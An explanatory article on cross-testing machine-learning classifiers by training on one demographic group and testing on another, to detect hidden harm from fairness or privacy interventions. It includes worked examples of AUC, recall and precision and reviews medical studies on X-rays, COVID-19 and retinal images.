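# Training on one demographic group and testing on another to check whether fairness or privacy methods damage a model

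## Classifiers, protected attributes and measures of performance

In a demographic cross-test, researchers train a machine-learning model on one group of people only, such as women, and test it on another, such as men, to check for hidden damage. The test matters most when someone has changed the model or its training to make its predictions fairer or to keep personal information private. Such a change, called an intervention, can make the model worse for some people without lowering its average performance. Researchers therefore run the cross-test on both the model with the intervention and a baseline model with the same design and training data but no intervention. Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022) did this in *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training* for a network that predicts from routine hospital measurements whether a patient has COVID-19.

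### From blood tests to a prediction

That network is a classifier, meaning a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, in this case "positive" and "negative". Its input, x, is a list of 30 numbers from the patient's arrival at hospital: 23 blood results, among them haemoglobin, platelets and creatinine, and seven vital signs such as heart rate and temperature. Its output is a score between 0 and 1, higher for patients who look more likely to have the disease. Rohanian and colleagues write any such network as

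f(x) = W·h(x)

where h, the encoder, is every layer of the network except the last, and W is the last layer. The encoder turns the patient's measurements into a new list of numbers, the hidden representation. The final layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose, to keep things small, that h(x) has three entries, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 1, 0.5 and 2. The total is 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the usual squeezing function (the logistic function) turns 2.5 into a score of about 0.92.

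Training adjusts the encoder and the final layer together until the scores agree with the known test results. Nobody decides what the entries of h(x) stand for, so the representation can contain any information in x, including information about who the patient is.

### Deleting the "sex" column

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic that an intervention is meant to hide or neutralise. The three in the COVID-19 study were sex, age and ethnicity. Leaving a patient's sex out of the input doesn't hide it from a classifier, because the classifier can infer it from the other inputs.

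Almeida, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Reference intervals for complete blood count parameters*, measured the blood of 2,417 healthy Brazilian adults. The normal range for haemoglobin was 13.2 to 16.7 grams per decilitre in men and 11.8 to 14.9 in women. A healthy adult with a reading of 16 is therefore probably a man, and one with a reading of 12.5 is probably a woman. Platelet counts are higher in women. Each reading alone is weak evidence of a patient's sex, but a classifier receives all of them at once. The COVID-19 study also uses eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, as an input. This is stronger evidence, because laboratories normally calculate eGFR from creatinine with a formula that includes the patient's age and sex.

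This is called redundant encoding, a term that appears in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) gives it as the reason why "fairness through unawareness", the policy of ignoring protected attributes, is ineffective. Redundant encoding also occurs outside medicine. For example, a name on a CV or a browsing history can reveal gender (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025).

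Blood results, taken together, are a strong indicator of a patient's sex. Zhen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-related molecular phenotypes in anxiety-depressive disorders*, trained a model to tell men from women using the routine blood results of 778 patients. Given one man and one woman at random, the model correctly identifies which is which about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, *A machine learning PROGRAM to identify COVID-19 and other diseases* reported 83% using blood-count data from 43,761 patients. Rohanian and colleagues got 91% from the inputs of their own classifier, but only 69% from the hidden representation of their baseline model, which was trained only to predict COVID-19. Ordinary training, without any intervention, had removed much of the information about sex, but not all of it.

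### Two reasons to hide an attribute

A fair model's predictions do not depend improperly on the protected attribute. Some dependence is proper. A model that predicts breast cancer should give most men low scores, because few men get the disease. Dependence is improper when the model uses sex as a shortcut in place of medical evidence, or reproduces a bias in its training labels. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that finding information about sex in a model's representation does not by itself show unfairness. If symptoms or disease rates differ between the sexes, a representation that contains only medically relevant features will still reveal the patient's sex.

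Privacy requires that nobody can recover the attribute from the model. Rohanian and colleagues consider an outsider who can see the network's internals, for instance because a hospital trains it on an external server, or because several hospitals train it jointly and send its parameters over a connection that may not be secure. They simulate this outsider with an attacker model, a separate network trained to predict the attribute from h(x). They count a classifier as private if the attacker does no better than always guessing the more common group. In their test data one sex made up 55% of patients, so that guess is right 55% of the time. An attacker may not need the internals. Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, consider one who sees only the predictions, and give the example of inferring a customer's race from a model that predicts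 mortgage eligibility.

The same technique can serve both fairness and privacy. For example, a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict each patient's sex from the hidden representation, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions worse, often through gradient reversal. The final layer then has less information with which to treat men and women differently, and an attacker can recover less about a patient's sex. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) applied this technique both to fairness and to removing private text from images. Aalmoes and colleagues found that adversarial debiasing, a fairness method in which the adversary works from the model's predictions, also protects against attacks that try to infer race or sex.

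Fairness and privacy overlap only partly, since privacy covers more than protected attributes. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) applied linear erasure to chest X-ray models. Linear erasure removes the directions in a model's representation that let a linear model predict an attribute, here sex, race and age. Gaps in missed diagnoses between age groups shrank, but an attacker could tell which patients' records were in the training data just as well as before.

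### Measuring performance

A classifier produces a score, and a doctor needs a yes or a no. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the output counts as a positive prediction. Take an invented classifier and 3,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the disease and 2,000 do not. With the threshold at 0.5, a confusion table sets the predictions against the truth:

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
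|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Does not have it | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,100 | 1,900 | 3,000 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of positives in the data tested: 1,000 / 3,000 = 0.33.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of true positives that the model finds: 800 / 1,000 = 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of true negatives that the model correctly leaves unflagged: 1,700 / 2,000 = 0.85.
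- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct: 800 / 1,100 = 0.73.

Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both have the 800 as their numerator. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, distinguish them by the group each is calculated over. Recall is the proportion of people who turn out to have the disease that the model had flagged, while precision is the proportion of flagged people who have the disease. A doctor seeing a flagged patient wants to know the precision, which, unlike recall, depends directly on prevalence.

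Recall, specificity and precision all need a threshold. AUC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; the percentages for telling men from women were AUCs. (The letters stand for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against 1 minus specificity at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals this probability.) Working it out takes the scores themselves. Suppose the invented classifier only ever gives four different scores:

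| Score | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 500 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 240 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,400 |

These are the same 3,000 patients. The rows at 0.8 and 0.6 add up to the 800 true positives and 300 false positives in the confusion table.

Pairing each of the 1,000 patients who have the disease with each of the 2,000 who do not gives 2 million pairs. Each of the 500 sick patients at 0.8 outscores the 1,940 patients without the disease in the rows below and ties with the 60 in the same row. With a tie counted as half a win, each sick patient at 0.8 has 1,970 wins, and the 500 together have 985,000. The same calculation for the other rows gives 546,000, 155,000 and 70,000 wins. The total is 1,756,000 wins out of 2 million, an AUC of 0.878.

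Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes everyone with a score of 0.4 a positive prediction, which adds 100 true positives and 300 false positives. Recall rises from 0.80 to 0.90, specificity falls to 0.70, and precision falls to 900 / 1,500 = 0.60. Raising the threshold to 0.7 instead lowers recall to 0.50 and increases precision to 0.89. The AUC is 0.878 in every case, because the count of pairs doesn't depend on the threshold. In a more drastic example from Van Calster and colleagues, dividing every score by 100 makes even patients at extreme risk look safe but leaves the AUC unchanged, because it depends only on the order in which the scores rank people.

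Choosing the threshold is more a medical question than a statistical one. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and Van Calster and colleagues describe 10% as a commonly recommended threshold for it. Using this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a patient with cancer. In a study of 894 women, the 10% threshold gave a recall of 0.95 (414 of 434 malignant tumours) and a precision of 0.72 (414 of 578 flagged patients).

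### A level average and a losing group

Every figure so far is an average over everyone tested. If the 3,000 invented patients are half men and half women, with 500 sick people and the same spread of scores in each group, the baseline model detects 400 of the 500 in each group at a threshold of 0.5. An intervention might then raise the scores of 40 sick women from 0.4 to 0.6 and lower the scores of 40 sick men from 0.6 to 0.4.

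| | Recall, baseline | Recall, with intervention | AUC, baseline | AUC, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.878 | 0.889 |
| Men | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.878 | 0.867 |
| Everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.878 | 0.878 |

Across all 3,000 patients, the number at each score is the same as before, so overall recall, specificity and precision cannot change at any threshold, and neither can AUC. But the model now misses 140 sick men, up from 100.

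If the group that loses is small, its loss can go unnoticed even when no other group gains. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sick patients belong to a minority, and the number of them the model detects falls from 80 to 60. Recall for the minority falls by 20 percentage points, but overall recall falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, which many hospitals might accept in exchange for privacy.

Real interventions produce opposing shifts of this kind. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 prediction tasks with tabular data, such as income and credit. There were large increases in recall for disadvantaged groups in 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks, and large decreases for traditionally privileged groups in 25.0% to 62.5%. Earlier studies of such methods on tabular data had looked mostly at overall performance. Changes with no fairness aim can also produce opposing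 shifts. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) covers language models compressed to make them cheaper to run. In one comparison, the overall score for stereotyped answers changed by only 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. For the occupation "secretary" alone, the interval ran from −77.7 to −14.1 points.

Reporting every measure separately for each group would catch the loss among men in the invented example, but it is less useful when only one model is available. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups when the groups themselves differ, for example in how common the disease is. A recall of 0.72 for men and 0.88 for women could therefore result from an intervention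 or have existed before it. Distinguishing between these requires the baseline model's figures for the same men and women.

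## What a cross-test is and how it differs from other subgroup tests

A model trained on everyone has learnt from examples of each group, so good results for men don't show whether the patterns it found in women also hold for men. A cross-test checks this by leaving men out of the training data and then testing the model on them. This matters for interventions that alter the hidden representation. Rohanian and colleagues worried that manipulating it directly could make a network generalise poorly to some groups of patients.

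### Eight results

Take sex as the protected attribute. Researchers train the baseline model twice, once on women only and once on men only, and then do the same with the intervention in place. They test each of these four networks on women and on men who were not in its training data, which gives eight results. Strictly speaking, only the four results with different training and test groups are cross-tests. The other four are within-group results, which act as controls. Here are eight invented AUCs:

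| Trained on | Tested on | Baseline | With intervention | Intervention effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women | 0.88 | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| Men | Women | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Men | Men | 0.84 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Women | Men | 0.82 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

Write B(s→t) for the performance of the baseline model trained on group s and tested on group t, and I(s→t) for the same with the intervention. Then:

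- intervention effect = I(s→t) − B(s→t)
- cross-group gap of the baseline on group t = B(t→t) − B(s→t)
- cross-group gap with the intervention = I(t→t) − I(s→t)
- difference between the gaps = [I(t→t) − I(s→t)] − [B(t→t) − B(s→t)]

On women, the baseline's gap is 0.88 − 0.85 = 0.03 and the gap with the intervention is 0.87 − 0.80 = 0.07, a difference of 0.04. On men, both gaps are 0.02, so the difference is zero. Rearranging the last formula shows that the difference between the gaps equals the within-group intervention effect minus the cross-group effect, which for women is −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04. The intervention therefore lowers the score by 0.01 in all four train-test combinations, and by a further 0.04 when a model trained on men is tested on women.

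A gap can also shrink because the model trained and tested on the same group gets worse. If the intervention had left the men-to-women result at 0.85 but lowered the women-to-women result from 0.88 to 0.83, the gap on women would have gone from 0.03 to −0.02. That would look like better generalisation, even though the model trained on men was no better at diagnosing women. The intervention effects therefore belong next to the gaps in any write-up.

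Domain adaptation research, which tries to make models work on data unlike their training data, has an older measure that avoids this problem. *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation* (2012) covers models that learn to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product, such as books, and then classify reviews of another, such as kitchen appliances. Its "transfer loss" is the adapted model's error across product types minus the baseline's error when trained and tested on the target type. Because the reference point is always the baseline, a worse within-group result for the adapted model cannot make its transfer loss look smaller. In AUC, the transfer loss on women in the table is 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08. The drawback is that this figure combines the 0.03 that the baseline already loses by training on men with the further 0.05 lost to the intervention.

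### What the controls rule out

Some of the drop from 0.87 to 0.80 may come from differences between the groups, but without the baseline model, a researcher might attribute all of it to the intervention. Ordinary models have cross-group gaps too. In *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations* (Wang, Erus and colleagues, 2023), a network trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease had an AUC of 0.942 on women when trained on women and 0.928 when trained on men.

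Leaving out the within-group results causes a different mistake, which is to read the whole drop in score between groups as a failure to generalise. The baseline model trained on women scores 0.88 on women and 0.82 on men, a drop of 0.06. A model trained on men scores only 0.84 on men, so 0.04 of the drop occurs because men are harder to predict in this example. The cross-group gap is the remaining 0.02.

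*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, makes the same point with photographs of wheat. A detector trained on European fields may do badly on North American ones, but if the plants grow more densely in North America, the wheat heads are harder to pick out and a detector trained there would struggle too. Only testing both detectors on the same fields isolates the effect of the training data. In medicine, the easier group can differ between datasets. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) reports chest X-ray models trained on 0%, 50% and 100% women. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models did better on men at every proportion in one dataset, and the trend was reversed in the other.

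Published studies often have only some of the eight results. The COVID-19 study reports only cross-group results, which can be used to calculate intervention effects but not gaps. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the full design. The researchers trained a baseline network and an adversarial one to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using training sets with different mixes of men and women, including men only and women only. They then tested both networks on each sex. After training on women only, the baseline network did better on women than on men, while the adversarial network did equally well on both.

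This result compares two test groups, so it includes any difference in how hard the two sexes are to diagnose, and it doesn't by itself show that the adversarial model succeeded. Results can also become equal because they improved for men or worsened for women. Telling these apart requires comparing the two models on the same test group. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the baseline ran in Keras and the adversarial model in PyTorch, and the difference in software framework could have affected the results.

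### Equal training sets

Suppose a hospital has records of 6,000 men and 2,000 women. A model trained on the men has three times as much training data, and might do better on women than a model trained on the women. The gap would then be negative because of the amount of data, not sex. The usual remedy is to randomly cut the larger set to the size of the smaller one. *REVELIO* (2025), which studied models that estimate a person's mental workload, ran its male–female comparisons both with all the data and with matched sizes.

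Fixing the number of training examples can change which group appears to matter. *DoDo Learning* (2023) concerns models that detect online abuse of footballers and members of parliament (MPs), with separate data for men and women in each profession. When the models trained on all the available data, leaving out female MPs hurt performance most. When the number of training examples was fixed, leaving out the male groups hurt more than leaving out the female ones.

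The two training sets need the same disease prevalence as well as the same size. With 2,000 people in each set, a prevalence of 10% in women and 30% in men gives one model 200 cases to learn from and the other 600. The model trained on men will also tend to give everyone higher scores, because the disease is more common in its training data. At a fixed threshold, it would flag more women than the model trained on women, raising recall and probably lowering precision, even if both models ranked women equally well. The test sets also need equal shares of positives when comparing precision between the sexes, because precision depends on prevalence.

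The Amazon benchmark meets both conditions because it has 2,000 labelled reviews for each product type, exactly half of them positive. Raumanns and colleagues also balanced age, putting equal numbers of patients above and below 60 into each set. If the men had been older than the women, a comparison of the sexes would partly have been a comparison of ages. All this matching leaves much less data to train on. Of their 35,884 usable images, each set for training and tuning kept 4,412.

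Sometimes the smaller group has too few people to train a model. For this case, *WILDS* suggests training on a mixture of both groups, keeping the total size the same, and testing only on the smaller group. The reference result may be a little low because the model has to fit two groups at once, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Four tests that resemble it

Researchers have several other ways to examine performance by group, and each answers its own question.

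| Test | Trained on | Tested on | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-test | One group | The other group | Do patterns learnt from one group hold for the other, and does the intervention change this? |
| Disaggregated evaluation | Everyone | Each group separately | How well does the finished model work for each group? |
| External validation | Patients of one hospital | Patients of another | Will the model work elsewhere? |
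| Leaving one group out | All groups but one | The group left out | Can a model that has seen several groups cope with a new one? |
| Varying the mix | Both groups, in changing proportions | Each group separately | How much does a group's performance depend on its share of the training data? |

Disaggregated evaluation is closest to real use, since a hospital will normally train on all the patients it has. Pfohl and colleagues describe how people commonly treat a difference in some measure between groups as evidence of unfairness. Running the evaluation on both models shows which groups gain and which lose, but not why the model works for men. A large enough network could learn one set of patterns for women and another for men, and do well on both groups even if neither set works for the other group.

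In external validation, many things change at once. Rohanian and colleagues also tested their models at three other English hospital trusts, where the share of patients with COVID-19 ranged from about 1.5% to 11%. Laboratory equipment and testing routines can differ between hospitals too, so a drop in performance does not by itself show that a difference between men and women is responsible. Nor does good performance at a hospital with a similar mix of patients show that a model trained on one sex would work on the other.

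The subgroup test most similar to a cross-test is one that leaves one group out. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) used hospitals and regions as the groups, training on several and testing on one that was left out. It compared seven methods meant to improve generalisation with ordinary training, and also trained an ordinary model on data from the left-out group as a reference. These are the same controls as in the eight-result design, except that only the baseline gets a within-group result. Leaving one group out is an easier test for the model than a cross-test, because training on several groups exposes it to some of the variation between groups. With only two groups, the tests are identical, because leaving one out means training on the other.

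The last test in the table becomes a cross-test when a group's share of the training data is 0% or 100%. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022) also tested mixes in between. It fitted lines to the AUC of Alzheimer's models against the sex mix of their training data, separately for male and female test subjects, and checked whether the slopes differed from zero. None of the slopes did for a logistic regression model.

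The intermediate steps show how quickly a problem at the extremes goes away. In the skin lesion study, the baseline did about equally well on both sexes when men made up only 5% of the training data, but it still did much better on men when women made up only 5%. A cross-test alone would miss this. Few real training sets contain no women or no men, so a cross-test is best seen as a stress test.

### When the groups are hard to separate

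The definition assumes that everyone belongs to exactly one of the two groups, but ethnicity records often break this assumption. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) note in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* that in the United States, "Hispanic/Latino" is an ethnicity that can overlap with several racial groups. If a researcher trains on Black patients and tests on Hispanic ones, a patient who is both could end up in the training set, the test set, or both. The model would then have trained on members of the test group, which would probably shrink the gap.

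Researchers can drop patients who belong to more than one group. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023), which includes an evaluation of a COVID-19 risk model, excludes people who marked two or more races. The result then holds only for people with a single recorded race. If the overlap is large enough, researchers can instead treat it as a separate group. Whichever rule they choose, they need to set it before seeing the results and apply it to both models.

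Age has no natural dividing line. Rohanian and colleagues split patients at 64, the average age in their data. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, object that such a split treats people just above and below the cut-off as very different when they are very similar. In a cross-test, a model trained on the "young" group has been trained on plenty of 63-year-olds, so 65-year-olds are easy cases. The result averages these with much harder cases, such as 90-year-olds, and can hide a failure among the oldest patients.

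Leaving an age gap between the groups gives a clearer test. Wang and colleagues found that an Alzheimer's model had an AUC of 0.935 on people up to 65 when trained on that age group, but 0.825 when trained on people over 80. However, we learn little from this test about the people in between. Trying several cutoffs and reporting the one with the most striking result is worse than using either adjacent or separated groups, because it exaggerates the difference between the groups, as Altman and Royston warn.

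"White" and "non-white" do not overlap by definition, but the COVID-19 study counted patients who had not stated their ethnicity as non-white, so that group may well include white people. Even with perfect records, the non-white category combines groups with little in common beyond not being white. Movva and colleagues examined risk scores across 418,000 emergency department visits and found that performance often varied more within broad racial groups than between them. For several outcomes and measures, it varied more among the five groups recorded as "Asian" than among the Asian, Black, white and Hispanic groups.

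A cross-test from white to non-white patients averages performance across many different groups, so a gain for Chinese patients could hide a loss for Bangladeshi patients. The reverse test differs because the model trains on a mixture of groups, and that variety may itself help it generalise.

The choice of categories also affects how well the intervention works. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) applied four fairness methods to the same data, using up to 15 ways of dividing it into groups. Some divisions greatly improved results, and others made them worse than using no fairness method. An intervention that hides only whether a patient is white may therefore do well or badly for reasons that a cross-test with the same two categories cannot reveal. If the ethnic groups in the test data are large enough, researchers can keep the broad training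 groups but report results for each ethnic group separately.

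## What single-group training shows when there is no intervention

Before using a cross-test to look for damage from an intervention, it helps to check on ordinary models whether the test can detect a loss at all. If a model trained on men does worse on women than a model trained on women, the test can detect a failure to generalise. Some studies find such a loss, some find none, and in at least one the models performed too poorly to tell.

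### Losses in X-rays and health records

In the clearest case, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained a network to detect 14 conditions, such as pneumonia and hernia, in chest X-rays. For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, they trained it once on men's images and once on women's, then tested both versions on each sex. They did this for 20 random splits of the data, each with 48,568 images, and the male and female sets had the same number of images of each disease. AUC fell consistently when the training and test sex differed, in both directions. Two other network designs and a second X-ray collection gave the same pattern. Raumanns and colleagues found a similar effect in skin lesion models, where their baseline got worse on men and better on women as the share of men in the training data fell.

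Larrazabal and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of male and female images. When one sex made up 25% of the training images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. With an even split, the model did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone, despite having half as many images of it. Either images of the other sex made up for the missing ones, or the extra same-sex images had been adding little. A hospital with balanced data might therefore never see the performance loss that appears in the cross-test.

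Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, found losses in a very different kind of data. Their model uses the health records of people with fatty liver disease to predict who will develop liver cancer within ten years. Records from just before a diagnosis often contain giveaway symptoms and tests, so the researchers hid the last part of each record, from six months to four years. These are the AUCs, with the cross-group gap for each sex:

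| Period hidden | Women, trained on women | Women, trained on men | Gap | Men, trained on men | Men, trained on women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.952 | 0.905 | 0.047 | 0.942 | 0.890 | 0.052 |
| 1 year | 0.920 | 0.878 | 0.042 | 0.908 | 0.848 | 0.060 |
| 2 years | 0.927 | 0.834 | 0.093 | 0.914 | 0.873 | 0.041 |
| 4 years | 0.828 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.838 | 0.773 | 0.065 |

The paper's text gives only the largest gap for each sex, 0.093 for women and 0.065 for men. The average is about 0.05 for both. All eight gaps are positive, but they come from largely the same patients, so they are much weaker evidence than eight separate studies. Only 272 of the 220,838 patients developed liver cancer, which probably explains why the gap for women more than doubles between one year and two and then almost disappears.

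The gaps may also be smaller than training on one sex alone would produce, because the "male" model may have already learnt from women. The researchers first trained the model on a larger set of liver cancer patients and healthy people, about half of them women, and they don't describe splitting this set by sex.

Training on both sexes gave the best liver cancer results, probably in part because it provided more data. With four years hidden, the AUC on women was 0.916, compared with 0.828 for the model trained on women. Kerr, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*, report that single-sex models did better. An aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's main artery, and their models predict whether it will stay stable or end in surgery or rupture. Averaged over five random splits, the AUC on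 women was 0.87 for a model trained on women and 0.80 for a model trained on everyone. For men the figures were 0.82 and 0.72. These results are fragile because only 36 women had an unstable aneurysm, which leaves about seven in each test set. The single-sex and general models also appear to have been tested on different sets of patients, which could explain some of the difference.

The disagreement affects anyone who replaces a missing within-group result with one from a model trained on both groups, as *WILDS* suggests for small groups. For liver cancer in women with four years hidden, this would raise the apparent gap from 0.022 to 0.110. (*WILDS* recommends keeping the total amount of data the same, which would probably reduce the distortion.) For aneurysms, the substitution would make any gap look smaller than it is.

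### Different inputs

A drop in performance between groups can have three causes, only some of which mean that the model has learnt something wrong. In the simplest case, the probability of an outcome y given a patient's measurements x is the same in both groups, but some values of x are common in one group and rare in the other. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If a model is trained on men, its training data may then include few examples of the measurements that are common in women, and its predictions for those measurements may be poor.

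Larrazabal and colleagues attribute their X-ray result to structural differences between male and female images. Their finding about balanced training fits this explanation, since one model performed well on both sexes once it had enough images of each. The finding doesn't prove the explanation, though, because a network with separate rules for men and women would perform just as well after balanced training.

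### A different link between inputs and outcome

The second possibility is that the same measurement means different things in the two groups, so the probability of y given x differs, which is often called concept shift. For example, a haemoglobin level of 12.5 is normal for a woman but low for a man. A model trained on women to detect anaemia would classify a man with this reading as healthy, and more data on women would not correct the error.

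Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, looked for such differences directly. They used brain scans of American children aged 9 to 11, taken at rest, which show how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. From these connections, their models predicted 36 measures of thinking, mood and behaviour. The researchers trained one model on African American children, one on the same number of white children, and one on an equal mix of the same total size. They tested all three on pairs of African American and white children with similar scores and background characteristics, and counted the measures on which one group had significantly better predictions:

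| Trained on | Better for white children | Better for African American children | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American children | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Equal mix | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| White children | 25 | 1 | 10 |

Training on African American children alone improved predictions for them, but predictions were still more accurate for white children on more of the measures. Some of that gap may be because white children are easier to predict, but the change from row to row shows the effect of the training data. Many of the comparisons are also between two poor predictions. Even when the training data included children of every ethnicity, the correlation between predicted and true scores was above 0.15 for only 10 of the 36 measures.

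The researchers then compared what the models had learnt. The patterns were broadly similar, but some brain connections had opposite effects on the models' predictions. For example, the models trained on African American children linked a stronger connection between certain visual and limbic regions to worse recall of earlier material, while those trained on white children linked it to better recall.

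This looks like a different link between inputs and outcome, but some of the disagreement may be chance. Two models trained on separate random samples of white children would also disagree, and comparing them would show how much disagreement to expect from chance alone. A real difference also doesn't have to be biological. Li, Bzdok and colleagues point out that social, economic, cultural and educational factors can complicate the search for a common pattern.

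### Reliance on a group marker

The third cause is that the model was working out each person's sex rather than predicting the outcome. If the outcome differs between men and women on average, that can be enough to do well on mixed data. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) found an example in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*. They used photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, from 3,000 people in Qatar to train networks to predict blood pressure, testosterone and other measurements.

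Their measure of success was R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average for everyone scores 0. The researchers trained models on women only and on men only, and tested each on people of the same sex. Since this roughly halves the data, they also trained on a random half of the whole dataset for comparison.

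| Predicted from the retina | All data | Random half | Women only | Men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Halving the training data hurt the testosterone model only a little, but restricting the data to one sex left it barely better than predicting the average. The model had mostly been predicting sex, which another network in the same study could predict from retinal images with an AUC of 0.97. A simple regression using only age and sex predicted testosterone better than the retinal images did. Single-sex training doesn't ruin every prediction, since the age model performed almost as well as before and the fat mass model fell somewhere in between.

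A model can get a high R² for testosterone by predicting only the average for each sex. In an invented example with equal numbers of men and women, men average 16 units with a standard deviation of 5, and women average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the model predicts 16 for every man and 1 for every woman, its average squared error is (25 + 0.25) / 2, or about 12.6. The variance across everyone is about 68.9, because the two averages are 15 units apart. R² is therefore 1 − 12.6 / 68.9 = 0.82 across everyone, but zero within either sex.

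A group marker is useless to a model during single-group training because everyone in the training data has the same one. Researchers can therefore see the collapse by comparing mixed training with within-group results. Gerrits and colleagues did not need to test a model on the opposite sex to find it.

The result of cross-testing the invented example would depend on the measure. A model trained on women would predict 1 for every man, giving an average squared error of 250 and an R² of 1 − 250 / 25 = −9. A model trained on men would have an R² of 0. This gap is large, but neither model distinguishes men with high testosterone from men with low testosterone, so a measure based on ranking, such as AUC, would show no gap.

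Disease models can take the same shortcut if the disease is more common in one sex in their training data. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* (2025) covers photoacoustic tomography, which builds images from the sound that tissue gives off when it absorbs laser light. One network identified patients' sex from calf images with an AUC of 0.75, about as well as another detected narrowed leg arteries (0.79). Both estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for sex ran from 0.52 to 0.94. The sex classifier also reached 0.81 on calf images of healthy volunteers from another dataset, so the signal was not limited to the original patients.

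This matters for judging interventions because hiding sex from the testosterone model would ruin its results on mixed data, even though the model had learned almost nothing about testosterone that could be lost.

### Studies that find little or no loss

Chung, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, trained models to predict which COVID-19 patients would become severely ill. The 5,601 patients were from South Korea, and the inputs included age, symptoms, existing illnesses and blood counts. Here are the AUCs for a neural network and for three methods that combine many decision trees:

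| Method | Women, trained on women | Women, trained on men | Men, trained on men | Men, trained on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.944 |
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.948 | 0.924 | 0.934 |
| XGBoost | 0.837 | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| AdaBoost | 0.857 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.945 |

The neural network's AUC was 0.004 lower on women and 0.022 lower on men when it was trained on the opposite sex instead of the same sex. With every other method, the model trained on the opposite sex did better, by about 0.09 on women. The abstract gives a different impression because it reports a fall in AUC from 0.97 to 0.95 in one direction. According to the tables, the 0.97 is for a network trained on both sexes, and the same-sex figure is 0.954.

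These results are too limited to show that sex makes no difference or that training on the opposite sex helps. The test data contained only 30 severely ill women and 28 severely ill men. At the chosen threshold, the neural network trained on women missed two of the women, and the one trained on men missed three. The networks also differed in design as well as training data, with 18 inputs for the one trained on men and 10 for the one trained on women.

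A chest X-ray study also found a negative result. Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, varied the share of men among the COVID-19 images from 0% to 100% in 11 steps, and average accuracy stayed between about 97% and 99%. Their test was much less demanding than that of Larrazabal and colleagues, whose findings it seems to contradict. They kept the images of people without COVID-19 half male and half female, so no model trained on one sex only. They also didn't report results separately for men and women.

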